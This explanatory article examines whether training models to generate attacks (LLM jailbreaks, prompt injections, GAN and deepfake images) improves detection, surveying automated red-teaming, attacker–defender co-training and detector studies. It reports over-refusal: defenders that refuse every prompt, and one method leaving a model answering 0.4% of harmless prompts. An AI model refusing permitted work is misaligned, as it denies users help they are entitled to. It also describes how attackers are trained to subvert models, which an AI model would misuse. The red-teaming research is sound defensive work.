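# Does training systems to generate attacks make them better at detecting attacks?

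## What the question asks and how it can be tested

In machine learning, an attack is an input or artefact made to deceive or subvert a system. A fake photograph can be an attack on a system that verifies images, and a disguised advertisement is an attack on a spam filter. Language models have led to new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file to override a model's instructions.

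Developers once relied mostly on attacks they found in the wild or wrote by hand. Now they often train a model, called the attacker, to produce them. Detectors and defenders both face these attacks. A detector labels an input as an attack or as benign. A defender has to respond safely to an attack, by refusing or ignoring it, but doesn't have to label anything.

Training a system to attack creates a skill that other people could misuse. Developers usually justify this risk by arguing that a system that learns to attack, or learns alongside one that does, should get better at catching attacks. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) describes universities that apply the same reasoning to students, teaching attack techniques on the theory that those who know the attacker's view understand security better than those who learn only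 protective measures.

### Three claims under one slogan

The claim that learning to attack teaches a system to detect can mean three things. The weakest version is that an attacker's output makes good training data for a separate detector or defender. A stronger version involves co-training, in which developers alternately update an attacker and a detector or defender, each against the other's latest version. The strongest version is that when one network plays both roles with the same weights, what it learns as an attacker improves its detection.

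Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming model, which finds weaknesses in other systems by attacking them with permission. OpenAI trained it simultaneously with a varied group of defender models (co-training), then used the finished attacker to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6 (training on generated attacks). It kept the attacker separate from the models it deploys to prevent public access to the malicious skills. Because GPT-5.6 was never the attacker in that project, its robustness cannot show that a network learns to detect attacks by learning to generate them.

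The case for generated attacks is mainly that they increase the supply of training examples. Human red-teamers work slowly, and OpenAI argues that they cannot produce the volume and variety that training needs. A detector that sees ten thousand variants of a disguised request has a fair chance of learning what the variants have in common. But the variants may be alike only because the same generator produced them. If the generator favours certain phrases, a detector can score almost perfectly by learning those phrases, and then miss attacks from other sources. Generators also tend to settle on a narrow range of tactics. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker trained against a fixed model ended up using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. A detector trained on those attacks would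 mostly see examples of that tactic.

Co-training can remedy this narrowing. Once the defender has learned the trick, the attacker gets no reward for using it and has to find another. The defender may also learn more from a stronger attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust when co-trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against a 7-billion-parameter one. That comparison varies the attacker's strength, though, and doesn't show whether a strong attacker that had stopped learning would have worked as well.

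Training an attacker and a defender against each other can also produce a defender that is safe but useless because it refuses every prompt. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this game in which the defender loses one point for an unsafe answer, scores zero for a refusal, and scores zero or more for a safe answer. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer scores higher than a refusal, a defender that refuses everything cannot improve its score by changing. The attacker cannot do better either, because a defender that always refuses always scores zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Developers can try to prevent this outcome by mixing in harmless prompts and penalising refusals of them, as Liu and colleagues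 did. The defender's usefulness then depends on how well those prompts represent what real users ask.

### Why skill at attacking may not carry over

The shared-weights claim is intuitively appealing. To disguise an attack convincingly, a network presumably has to represent what makes a disguise convincing, and it might use the same representation to detect disguised attacks.

But a generator needs only one attack that works, while a detector must catch every attack and let benign inputs through. If a detector stops 99% of attempts, an attacker with a hundred independent tries still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker that has found a reliable tactic can earn its full reward without learning anything about other tactics. The attacker's task may also have no equivalent to leaving harmless messages alone, because a reward for successful jailbreaks doesn't require knowing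 what an innocent question about chemistry looks like.

Sharing weights between attacker and defender may even do harm. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized outputs less likely. La Malfa and colleagues analyze the case where one network plays both roles and the attacker's loss is the defender's gain. If the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack prompt less likely. The network then generates fewer of the prompts it already handles, without necessarily discovering harder ones. If the attack succeeds, the update makes the attack prompt more likely and the unsafe reply less likely, and both changes affect the same parameters. The researchers argue that the network ends up mediocre in both roles.

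To fix this, they freeze the base model and train two small add-on modules, called adapters, one for each role. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) explains that the attacker's and defender's updates then no longer change the same parameters, but the attacker still influences the defender through the conversations that the defender trains on. Any benefit from the attacker's training therefore reaches the defender as data. A good result from this kind of co-training on a shared base model does not support the idea that attack skill inside a network turns into detection skill.

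### Detecting, resisting and recognising

Researchers often measure robustness to attacks rather than detection. OpenAI rewarded its defender models for resisting an injection and completing their original task, but not for labelling the injection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives its defender the goal of deflecting harmful requests by replying with safe information close to what the user asked for. A model can be robust in these ways without being able to tell an attack from a harmless input. For example, a model that never obeys instructions in web pages will resist every injection on a web page, including ones it could not have identified. A model may also correctly label a request as a jailbreak and then comply with it.

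A defender can look safer by answering fewer prompts of any kind, so a robustness test that uses only harmful prompts can miss refusals of harmless ones, which are the equivalent of false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested an existing safety-training method, LLM-LAT, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It brought harmful answers close to zero, but the model also went from answering 92.4% to 0.4% of a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

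Self-recognition is another separate ability. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the best generator of fake news was also the best detector, but it tested whether a model could pick out articles written by a slightly later version of itself. A network may do well at this because it has learned the statistical patterns of its own text. Such a detector should correctly label a truthful article from the generator as machine-written and a human propagandist's lie as human-written, without having learned anything about deception.

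### How a moved threshold looks like progress

Three measures recur in this field. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that a detector flags as attacks. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random benign input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

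Suppose a detector receives 1,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks. The developers then train the detector further and run it on the same messages.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Benign messages flagged, of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 10% |
| Precision (share of flagged messages that are attacks) | 77% | 47% |
| ASR, if every missed attack succeeds | 40% | 20% |

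A developer who reported only the last row could claim that training had halved the attack success rate, even though the detector may have learned nothing. Most detectors compute a score for each message and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, and it requires no training.

A lower threshold could explain the entire gain. Flagging extra messages at random until 90 benign ones had been flagged would have raised the number of attacks caught only from 60 to about 63, so the additional catches do reflect real information about which messages are attacks. But the original detector's scores may already have contained that information. Suppose the scores of attacks and of benign messages follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the simplest textbook model. The original detector, with its threshold lowered until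 it flagged 90 benign messages, would then have caught about 85 attacks, five more than the trained detector caught. Under the same model, AUROC falls slightly after training, from about 0.95 to 0.93. The figures in the table are therefore compatible with training having made the detector a little worse at telling attacks from benign messages.

Real scores need not follow bell curves, and two points cannot settle whether training helped. A better test compares the detectors at equal false positive rates. In the example, the developers can raise the trained detector's threshold until it flags 18 benign messages, then count the attacks it still catches. If it catches more than 60, training has helped at that operating point. AUROC also avoids the confusion because it does not depend on the threshold chosen, but it averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, such as one that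 makes a mail filter block a third of legitimate mail. For a system in use, the share of attacks caught at a low, fixed false positive rate is usually more informative.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were attacks, the same catch rates and false positive rates would give a precision of about 23% before training and 7% afterwards, so more than nine in ten alarms after training would be false.

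Psychologists have debated the same question about people. In Bad News, a free browser game, players spread misinformation and win followers through techniques such as impersonation and trolling. The designers hope that playing will make people harder to fool. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of this game and a similar one. They used curves that separate how well players distinguish true news from fake and how readily they call any news false. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more likely to call all news false but no better at telling the two apart.

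A study of 1,002 people in India seemed to show a real improvement, but all its participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the design with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination. They had planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

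Substantial evidence supports the other side. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discrimination, and that neither made people more suspicious in general. This doesn't settle the question, but the result for videos makes it harder to credit the improvement to practice at attacking, because people who watch a video don't practise. Perhaps learning about the techniques helps, whether or not people ever use them.

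### An experiment that would isolate transfer

The same doubt applies to machines. A network trained as an attacker is also exposed to many attacks and receives a lot of extra training. Either could improve detection, even if playing the attacker does not.

To separate them, researchers would start with two copies of the same base model and train both as detectors on the same attacks and benign inputs. One copy would also train as an attacker, while the other would train on a neutral task, such as writing ordinary text, with the same amount of computation. Because the attacking copy generates new attacks as it learns, it would be exposed to examples that the other copy is not. The researchers would therefore have to save those attacks, along with a record of which ones succeeded, and include them in the detector training of both copies. If the attacking copy still detects better, then training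 as an attacker has improved detection beyond the effect of the extra examples.

The test set needs held-out attacks, which are of a kind or from a generator that neither copy saw in training. Otherwise a good score may reflect familiarity with one attacker's patterns. The test set also needs benign inputs, including some that look like attacks, and researchers have to compare the copies at equal false positive rates. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show whether the difference between the copies exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

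The other two claims call for simpler comparisons. To test training on generated attacks, researchers can train one detector on the generated examples and another on the same number of examples from an existing collection. To test co-training, they can hold the number of attacks fixed and compare an attacker that keeps adapting with one that has stopped. The technical paper on OpenAI's red-teaming model, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), includes a similar comparison between co-training and frozen attackers.

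Something close to the full experiment has been done with people. In 2007 Martin Mink ran two short security courses at a German university, described in his dissertation, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (Mink, 2009). He sorted about 40 students by prior knowledge, then randomly assigned them to a course with either attack or defensive exercises. Afterwards both groups searched a Linux system for twelve planted problems and carried out three configuration tasks, for a maximum of 15 points. The attack group averaged 6.11 points and the defence group 5.70, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students with little prior knowledge scored almost the same in either course (5.41 and 5.45). Among the more experienced students, the attack group averaged 6.82 and the defence group 5.96, but this is weak evidence at best because each subgroup had only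 about ten students.

Mink's study also had two problems that are familiar in machine learning research. First, he could not devise separate attack and defence exercises for firewalls or web applications, so both groups did the same ones, which would tend to shrink any difference between the courses. Second, his test provided little information about false alarms. Only one of the twelve problems was a decoy, a harmless file that a scanning tool reports as malicious, and one decoy is not enough to estimate a false positive rate.

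The nearest equivalent for language models is an experiment by Liu and colleagues, which compared a model trained only as a defender with one trained as both attacker and defender, using the same weights for both roles. Both models started from the same base model and were tested on harmful and harmless prompts, controls that many studies lack. But the model that played both roles received 50% more training samples and trained against newly written attacks, while the other trained on a fixed collection. If the model that played both roles defends better, the cause could be the attacker role, the additional training or the newly written attacks, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

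## GAN discriminators and deepfake detectors

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the simplest form of co-training, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a pair of neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from a collection of real images rather than from the generator. The generator is an attacker and the discriminator is a detector. An attack succeeds when the discriminator rates a generated image as likely to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who both improve by competing with each other.

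A GAN's discriminator can show what a detector learns from long practice against an attacker that keeps improving. Because the generator and discriminator have separate weights, a GAN can't show whether a network that learns to forge also learns to detect as a result. Developers usually want only the generator and discard the discriminator, but some researchers have tried to use it.

### How the two networks train each other

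Each round of training has two steps. In the first, the discriminator scores a batch of real images and a batch of fresh fakes, and an update to its weights raises its scores for the real images and lowers them for the fakes. In the second, the generator makes another batch, and an update to the generator's weights shifts its output in whatever direction raises the discriminator's scores. Both steps act on the same quantity:

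V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

Here D(x) is the discriminator's score for image x, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from random input z. V reaches its maximum, zero, when every real image scores 1 and every fake scores 0. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's lower it, so the literature calls this a minimax game.

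A discriminator that detects fakes too easily gives the generator almost no signal to learn from. Early in training, the fakes are so bad that they score close to 0. If a small improvement doubles a fake's score from 0.001 to 0.002, log(1 − D) changes by only about 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D instead, which changes by about 0.69 for the same improvement.

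For any fixed generator, one can work out exactly what a perfect discriminator would do. Let p_data(x) be the density of real images at x, meaning how thickly real images crowd around that point, and let p_g(x) be the density of the generator's images there. The point x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x) / D(x) = p_g(x) / (1 − D(x)), and so the optimal score is

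D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and fake images, this score is the share of images at that point that are real. Where p_data is 0.02 and p_g is 0.06, fakes are three times as common as real images, so the score is 0.25.

Suppose a different generator produces an image where p_data is 0.02 and p_g is 0. A perfect discriminator would give this fake a score of 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, meaning certainly real, because the formula has no term for a second generator. Where both densities are zero, as they would be for an attack unlike anything in the training data, the formula gives 0/0, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. A real network will still output some number, but nothing in the training objective determines what it is.

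The formula also leaves out the generator's past output, since it contains only the current p_g. If the generator switches from one kind of fake to another, the optimal discriminator no longer has to give the old kind a low score. A real discriminator may keep some of what it learned, but scoring the old fakes correctly doesn't increase V.

Putting the optimal score back into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the real distribution exactly. If it improves enough to do so, both densities at our point are 0.02 and the score is 0.5, as it is at every other point where images occur. The discriminator can then do no better than guess, because the real and generated distributions no longer differ.

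A GAN's generator has fully succeeded only when the discriminator can no longer pick out its fakes, which is a problem for anyone hoping that co-training will also yield a good detector. In practice, generators fall short of this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* that no GAN architecture of the time trained all the way to equilibrium. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the ideal analysis does not hold for finite models and samples, and that training can run in cycles or collapse onto a few kinds of output. A discriminator therefore finishes training with some ability to tell real images from fakes. Whether that ability is useful against anything except its own generator is an empirical question.

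### Discriminators as anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns from normal examples and flags whatever departs from them. A discriminator also learns to tell real data from other data, but the other data all comes from one particular generator. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard, 2018) quotes Goodfellow's warning that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things". He expected it to help only where the generator's output resembles the anomalies to be detected.

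Haloui and colleagues, who wanted to find faults in aircraft sensor data, tested the idea on simpler problems. They used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant less prone to collapse. Its discriminator, called a critic, gives an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and a constraint limits how fast that score can change as the input changes. In a test with points in a plane, where the normal data came from seven clusters, points far from the clusters tended to get scores outside the normal range. But when the researchers trained a GAN on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 9, the critic failed to separate zeros from the other digits. They suspected that it failed because the images had many more dimensions, since a digit image has 784 pixels and a point in the plane has two coordinates.

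Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, make the case for the discriminator. They observe that the equilibrium argument assumes a smooth distribution of real data, whereas actual training uses a finite set of examples that no generator matches perfectly. For a Wasserstein GAN they prove that the best critic's score at a point x, within the region that the generator covers, is the largest value of

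(score of training example x_i) − (distance from x to x_i)

taken over all the training examples. The score therefore falls as one moves away from real examples, which is what an anomaly detector needs. The generator's failures do the teaching. A badly generated shirt with asymmetrical sleeves, to take their example, gives the critic practice on something that is almost a shirt.

The theorem has the same limit as Goodfellow's warning. Away from the training examples and the region the generator covers, the critic's score doesn't affect the objective, so it could be anything. Han and colleagues try to enlarge the region covered by training three generators against three discriminators, updating a randomly chosen pair each time. They tested these ensembles on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by treating each class in turn as the anomaly and training on the other nine.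 The best existing single model in their comparison, Skip-GANomaly, had an average AUROC of 0.731, and an ensemble of such models reached 0.868. Ensembles also raised the average AUROC of the three other GAN designs they tested.

The improvement was uneven. Skip-GANomaly's AUROC rose from 0.448 to 0.998 when birds were the anomaly, but it fell from 0.931 to 0.764 for frogs and also fell for cars and planes. Han and colleagues took the single model's figures from its original paper, so differences in implementation may account for part of the gap.

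These systems also don't use the discriminator's real-or-fake classification directly. Their generators compress an image with an encoder and rebuild it with a decoder. The anomaly score combines the error in the rebuilt image with the difference between the discriminator's internal representations of the original and the copy. Detection improved as Han and colleagues gave that difference more weight, so the discriminator had learned something useful for comparing an image with its copy. This is a different task from judging whether a single image is genuine.

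Broader comparisons suggest that this knowledge is hard to exploit without examples of the anomalies. In *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018) compared six methods on 35 non-image datasets. One was k-nearest neighbours, which scores an item by its distance from the closest training examples and involves no attacker or neural network. When they chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, a GAN variant had the best average rank, 1.99, against 3.94 for nearest neighbours. They then simulated an analyst who can inspect only the most suspicious 1% of items when choosing settings. Nearest neighbours came first at 2.14, the GAN variant fell to 4.30, and the plain GAN came last at 4.97.

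A later and larger study, *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020), found a stronger version of the same pattern in photographs where the anomaly was a different kind of object. The GAN variant was the best method by a wide margin when the researchers used known anomalies to choose settings, and the worst when they had none. They conjecture that with enough known anomalies, choosing settings amounts to ordinary supervised training. If so, much of the GAN's apparent success at detecting unknown anomalies came from being tuned on examples of them.

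In *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs*, Tian, Su and Yin (2022) train the discriminator to give low scores both to generated images and to a collection of known anomalies. They do this after observing that scores based on a discriminator generally do worse than scores based on how well a GAN rebuilds an image. If we ignore the extra input that their discriminator receives, the density of the collected anomalies becomes a third term in the denominator of the optimal score. At the point where p_data was 0.02 and p_g was 0, an anomaly density of 0.06 would lower the score from 1 to 0.25. This fixes the blind spot for anomalies like those in the collection, but detecting other kinds still depends on their resemblance to something in the discriminator's training data.

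### Training a fresh detector on one generator's images

A simpler approach is to ignore the discriminator, finish training the generator, and use its images to train a new detector. This trains the detector on generated attacks without the problem of a generator that keeps changing. Researchers can then test the detector on images from other generators.

Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale. They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by 20 copies of a GAN called ProGAN, each trained on a different category of photograph. They randomly blurred or compressed many of the training images to imitate what happens to pictures online. They then tested the classifier on images from ProGAN and ten generators not used in training. They measured average precision, which, like AUROC, depends only on how well a detector ranks fakes above real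 images. On their test sets, random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

The classifier did surprisingly well on GANs with designs different from ProGAN's. With blurring and compression each applied to half the training images, it scored 98.5% on StyleGAN, 96.8% on CycleGAN and 88.2% on BigGAN. A version with lighter blurring and compression scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after the paper was first written. More variety in the training images helped up to a point. A classifier trained on two of the 20 categories averaged 81.3% across the 11 generators, and one trained on 16 averaged 91.4%, but adding the last four brought no further gain.

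Detection was worse when the fakes came from a different kind of process. The classifier trained with heavier blurring and compression scored 66.3% on face-swapped images and 63.9% on images from a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs. On photographs altered with Photoshop's face-warping tool, the detector performed at chance.

Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, were a harder test for the ProGAN-trained classifier. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) ran the classifier on images from two diffusion models and from an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E.

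| Source of the fakes | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 62.9% | 1.4% |
| GauGAN | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| Latent diffusion | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Guided diffusion | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| DALL-E imitation | 4.9% | 0.4% |

When tested on the newer generators, the detector called almost every image real, including at least 95% of the fakes. Ojha and colleagues attribute this to the detector learning the easiest way to solve its training task, which was to look for a characteristic pattern that ProGAN leaves in its images. It had no need to learn what real photographs have in common, so "real" became what they call a sink class, which holds everything without the GAN pattern. The perfect discriminator makes the same mistake, in idealised form, when it gives another generator's fake a score of 1.

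Part of the failure came from the classifier's threshold. When Ojha and colleagues set the threshold using the test images themselves, accuracy on latent diffusion rose from 51.3% to 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the classifier's scores contained some information about diffusion fakes, but not much.

Their remedy was to use CLIP, a network that had learned to match 400 million images with their captions, without changing its weights. To classify an image, they compared CLIP's representation of it with those of known real photographs and ProGAN fakes, and chose the label of the nearest ones. On unseen diffusion and DALL-E-style images, this method averaged 82% to 84% accuracy, compared with 53% to 58% for variants of the trained classifier. With one common setting of the latent diffusion model, however, its accuracy was only about 72%.

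Ojha and colleagues also trained the whole CLIP network on the ProGAN images. Its average accuracy across all the generators was 60.6%, compared with 84.3% when CLIP was frozen, although both systems started from the same weights and were trained on the same fakes. Full training slightly lowered accuracy even on ProGAN, from 99.5% to 98.9%, and lowered it on nearly every other generator. The researchers think the network had fitted ProGAN's traces too closely. The frozen network did better because it had learned from a wide range of ordinary images, and freezing a similar network that had learned from a narrower collection did not work.

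Later detectors perform much better with the same narrow training data. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports a detector that also learns only from ProGAN fakes and real photographs, and averages 97.3% accuracy on the benchmark that grew out of Ojha and colleagues' work. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 94.6%. The training fakes still come from ProGAN, so the progress must come from better detectors, not better attacks. But the benchmark's generators were all available by early 2023, and researchers have had years to develop methods with those test images in mind.

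### Using thousands of attackers

A detector trained on one generator's fakes may learn only the traits of that generator, so an obvious answer is to train on many. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, about 34 times as many generators as in the largest earlier dataset. A program downloaded 4,763 models that hobbyists and developers had shared on the website Hugging Face and generated about 400 images with each. Park and Owens added models of other designs by hand, along with images from 11 commercial models, such as Midjourney and DALL-E 3, which they kept for testing. They tested the detector on images from 21 generators it had not seen and on four existing benchmarks.

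The most informative experiment held the total number of training images fixed and varied only the number of generators they came from. Detection improved as the number of generators rose, so the improvement can't be due to more training images. The added generators were all latent diffusion models, and many were adaptations of Stable Diffusion. Yet detection also improved on images from GANs and other designs, and the gain was largest for the designs least like those in training.

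Small differences between related models seem to affect detection more than one might expect. Park and Owens note that details such as how a developer resized or compressed the training pictures can strongly affect whether a detector catches a model's output. A detector trained on thousands of variants can't rely on any one of these details. They also found that adding more images from the same model brought diminishing returns. Adding generators of different designs helped significantly, since detectors still did not carry over fully from one design to another.

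Park and Owens's results help explain Ojha and colleagues' finding about frozen networks. Training whole networks on real and fake images had generalised badly when the fakes came only from ProGAN, but Park and Owens found that it generalised well when the fakes came from many generators. Training on fakes apparently harms generalisation when the fakes are too similar. For a developer who wants a better detector, this suggests collecting many mediocre generators before building one very good one. It also weakens the case for creating new attack capability, because Park and Owens used generators that were already public and built almost none themselves.

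### Deepfakes without a forger

Face-swapping offers a still more extreme case, in which the training fakes come from no generative model at all. In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022) make a fake from a single photograph of a face by pasting the face back onto itself. Their program

- makes two copies of the photograph and slightly changes the colour or sharpness of one of them;
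- resizes one copy, the source, and shifts it a little;
- draws a mask around the face and distorts the mask's outline;
- uses the mask to blend the source's face into the other copy.

The result shows the same person with the same expression, so it would not mislead anyone. But it contains faults common in real face swaps, such as a faint boundary around the face, misplaced features, and skin that doesn't quite match its surroundings. Because the program adds these faults in small, random amounts, they are hard to see, and a detector can't rely on obvious clues.

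Shiohara and Yamasaki trained a detector on real video frames and these self-blended images, without using any deepfakes, even to choose the final version. They tested it on five collections of deepfake videos. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best competing detector whose training included deepfakes.

| Test collection | Self-blended images only | Best competitor trained with deepfakes |
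|---|---|---|
| DeepFakeDetection | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| Celeb-DF | 0.932 | 0.869 |
| DeepFake Detection Challenge, preview | 0.862 | 0.809 |
| FFIW-10K | 0.848 | 0.745 |
| DeepFake Detection Challenge, public test | 0.724 | 0.710 |

The detectors differ in architecture as well as in training data, so the table can't show that training on homemade fakes works better than training on real ones. Another result in the same paper supports using real ones. Face X-ray, an earlier detector, learns from blended pairs of faces. In its developers' tests, adding deepfakes to the training set raised its AUROC from 0.935 to 0.954 on the DeepFakeDetection collection and from 0.712 to 0.809 on the challenge preview, so the deepfakes evidently contained something that the blended faces lacked. Even so, a detector can perform well without a capable attacker to train against if its designers know which traces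 an attack leaves.

That knowledge also limits the method. There is little reason to expect a detector of blending faults to catch a picture that a model generates from scratch, because such a picture has no pasted face and need not have a blending boundary.

The lowest score in the table, 0.724, comes from videos that the organisers of a detection contest had degraded with compression, noise and reduced resolution. Fakes on social media go through similar treatment, and the drop from 0.976 to 0.724 gives some idea of how much it can lower a detector's score, although the collections differ in other ways too. The fakes in DeepFakeDetection show consenting actors, and researchers made those in Celeb-DF from celebrity videos on YouTube, so neither collection consists of fakes made to deceive the public. Detection is also harder outside the laboratory because someone with that aim can, as Wang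 and colleagues point out, generate many images and publish only one that gets past a detector.

### Asking the generator to rebuild the image

The deepfake detectors described so far learn from finished fakes but don't otherwise use the generators that made them. Other detectors use the generator itself, as Han and colleagues' ensembles partly did, by checking how well it can reproduce a given image. This comes closer to the idea that being able to make something helps in recognising it.

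After their critic failed to detect zeros, Haloui and colleagues tried the generator of the same GAN. A generator trained only on the digits 1 to 9 should be unable to produce a good zero. To test an image, they searched for the random input that brought the generator's output closest to that image, then measured the remaining error. More than half of the zeros stood out clearly from the other digits. The search was slow, so they trained an encoder network to predict the right input directly.

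The method with the encoder worked much better than the critic had. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most anomalies with few false alarms. With zero as the anomaly, the area was 97%, against 80% for an earlier GAN method and 52% for a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model. The figures for the rival methods came from other papers, in one case read off a graph, so small differences mean little, but the new method led on all ten digits. It did worst on the digit 1, with 51%, perhaps because a generator that can draw the other nine digits can also draw a plain stroke, so a 1 doesn't look anomalous.

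Here the generator's skill does contribute to detection. Haloui and colleagues credit their results to how well their GAN had captured the normal data, and a generator that reproduced only some kinds of normal image would cause false alarms about the rest. But that skill was in drawing normal digits, and the generator never produced an anomaly or learned what one looks like. It helped because it had learned what is ordinary, as CLIP had in Ojha and colleagues' experiments.

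Reconstruction can also test whether a particular generator made an image. Every image from a GAN has some random input that reproduces it exactly, whereas a photograph usually has none, so here a very small error suggests a fake. The test requires a search that finds the right input and access to the generator, which the makers of commercial systems rarely give. Compressing or resizing the image also introduces errors. The test becomes less reliable as the generator gets better at reproducing real photographs, because the difference in error between a photograph and one of the generator's own images shrinks. Like the test that Zellers and colleagues gave their news generator, this one uses a generator to detect its own output, and it can't show whether an image from any other source is genuine.

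### Skill or fingerprints

A detector trained on generated images may benefit from the generator's skill, because it has to learn deeper flaws to recognize convincing fakes. Or it may learn fingerprints, which are traces that a generator leaves in its images regardless of how convincing they are. Producing images with these fingerprints does not require training a capable attacker.

Several observations suggest that detectors rely on fingerprints left by the generator. Wang and colleagues sorted generated images by their detector's "fakeness" score. For most generators, they saw little relation between this score and how realistic the images looked. The exceptions were BigGAN and StarGAN, whose higher-scoring images tended to look worse. They also filtered the images to bring out fine detail and averaged them. Most generators left regular patterns of dots or lines that real photographs lacked.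 A likely source is upsampling, the step in which a network enlarges a small internal grid into a full-sized picture.

If upsampling leaves the trace, a network that only copies photographs should leave it too. Wang and colleagues tested detectors from an earlier team, which had trained one on CycleGAN's images and another on copies of real images. An autoencoder built like CycleGAN's generator made the copies and imitated its artefacts. Across the 11 generators, the first detector averaged 77.6% and the second 75.5%. When the earlier team trained detectors on the images' frequency patterns instead of their pixels, the order reversed, with 73.2% for CycleGAN output and 76.5% for the imitations. On this evidence, the GAN's ability to produce a convincing new image added almost nothing to detection.

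Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2021) took the idea further in *Self-supervised GAN Detector*. They trained three autoencoders to copy photographs of horses. The first shrinks the picture heavily and enlarges it again in six steps, the second does so in a single step, and the third does not resize it. They then trained a detector to tell the photographs from the copies, without using any GAN images. It averaged 78.0% accuracy on seven generators, compared with 73.6% for the best competing detector trained on ProGAN fakes.

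The result was less clear by average precision. The detector trained on copies scored 86.5%, while Wang and colleagues' method scored 89.3% when trained on ProGAN fakes and real photographs from all 20 categories. That version ranked images better, but its accuracy was only 71.2% because its threshold was badly placed. When trained on horses alone, the same method reached an average precision of only 66.5%. By this measure, copies of one kind of photograph were much better training material than ProGAN fakes of the same kind, and almost as good as ProGAN fakes of 20 kinds.

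One experiment suggests that the generator's training plays some role. Wang and colleagues also made training images with deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to one picture at a time. The resulting detector averaged 70.3%, against 90.8% for the one trained on ProGAN's images with the same blurring and compression. Its results were also erratic, with a perfect score on StarGAN and close to chance on StyleGAN. But this doesn't show that realism made the difference, because training also changes a network's weights and therefore the traces it leaves in images.

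None of these comparisons varies the generator's skill alone. A cleaner experiment would save one GAN at several stages of its training, generate the same number of images from each, and train a separate detector on each set. The architecture would stay the same while the images became more convincing. If detectors trained on the later images caught more fakes from unfamiliar generators at the same false positive rate, the generator's skill would explain some of the benefit now attributed mostly to its fingerprints.

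## Text generators used to detect machine-written text

Most image detectors are separate networks from the generators whose output they examine. With text, a developer can turn the generator itself into a detector by adding only a small layer that sorts articles into human-written and machine-written. If learning to generate text helps a network detect machine-written text, a converted generator should beat detectors that were not built from generators. Zellers and colleagues tested this with Grover, a language model that writes news articles, and their result was the strongest early evidence that learning to generate helps with detection.

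### Grover as forger and detector

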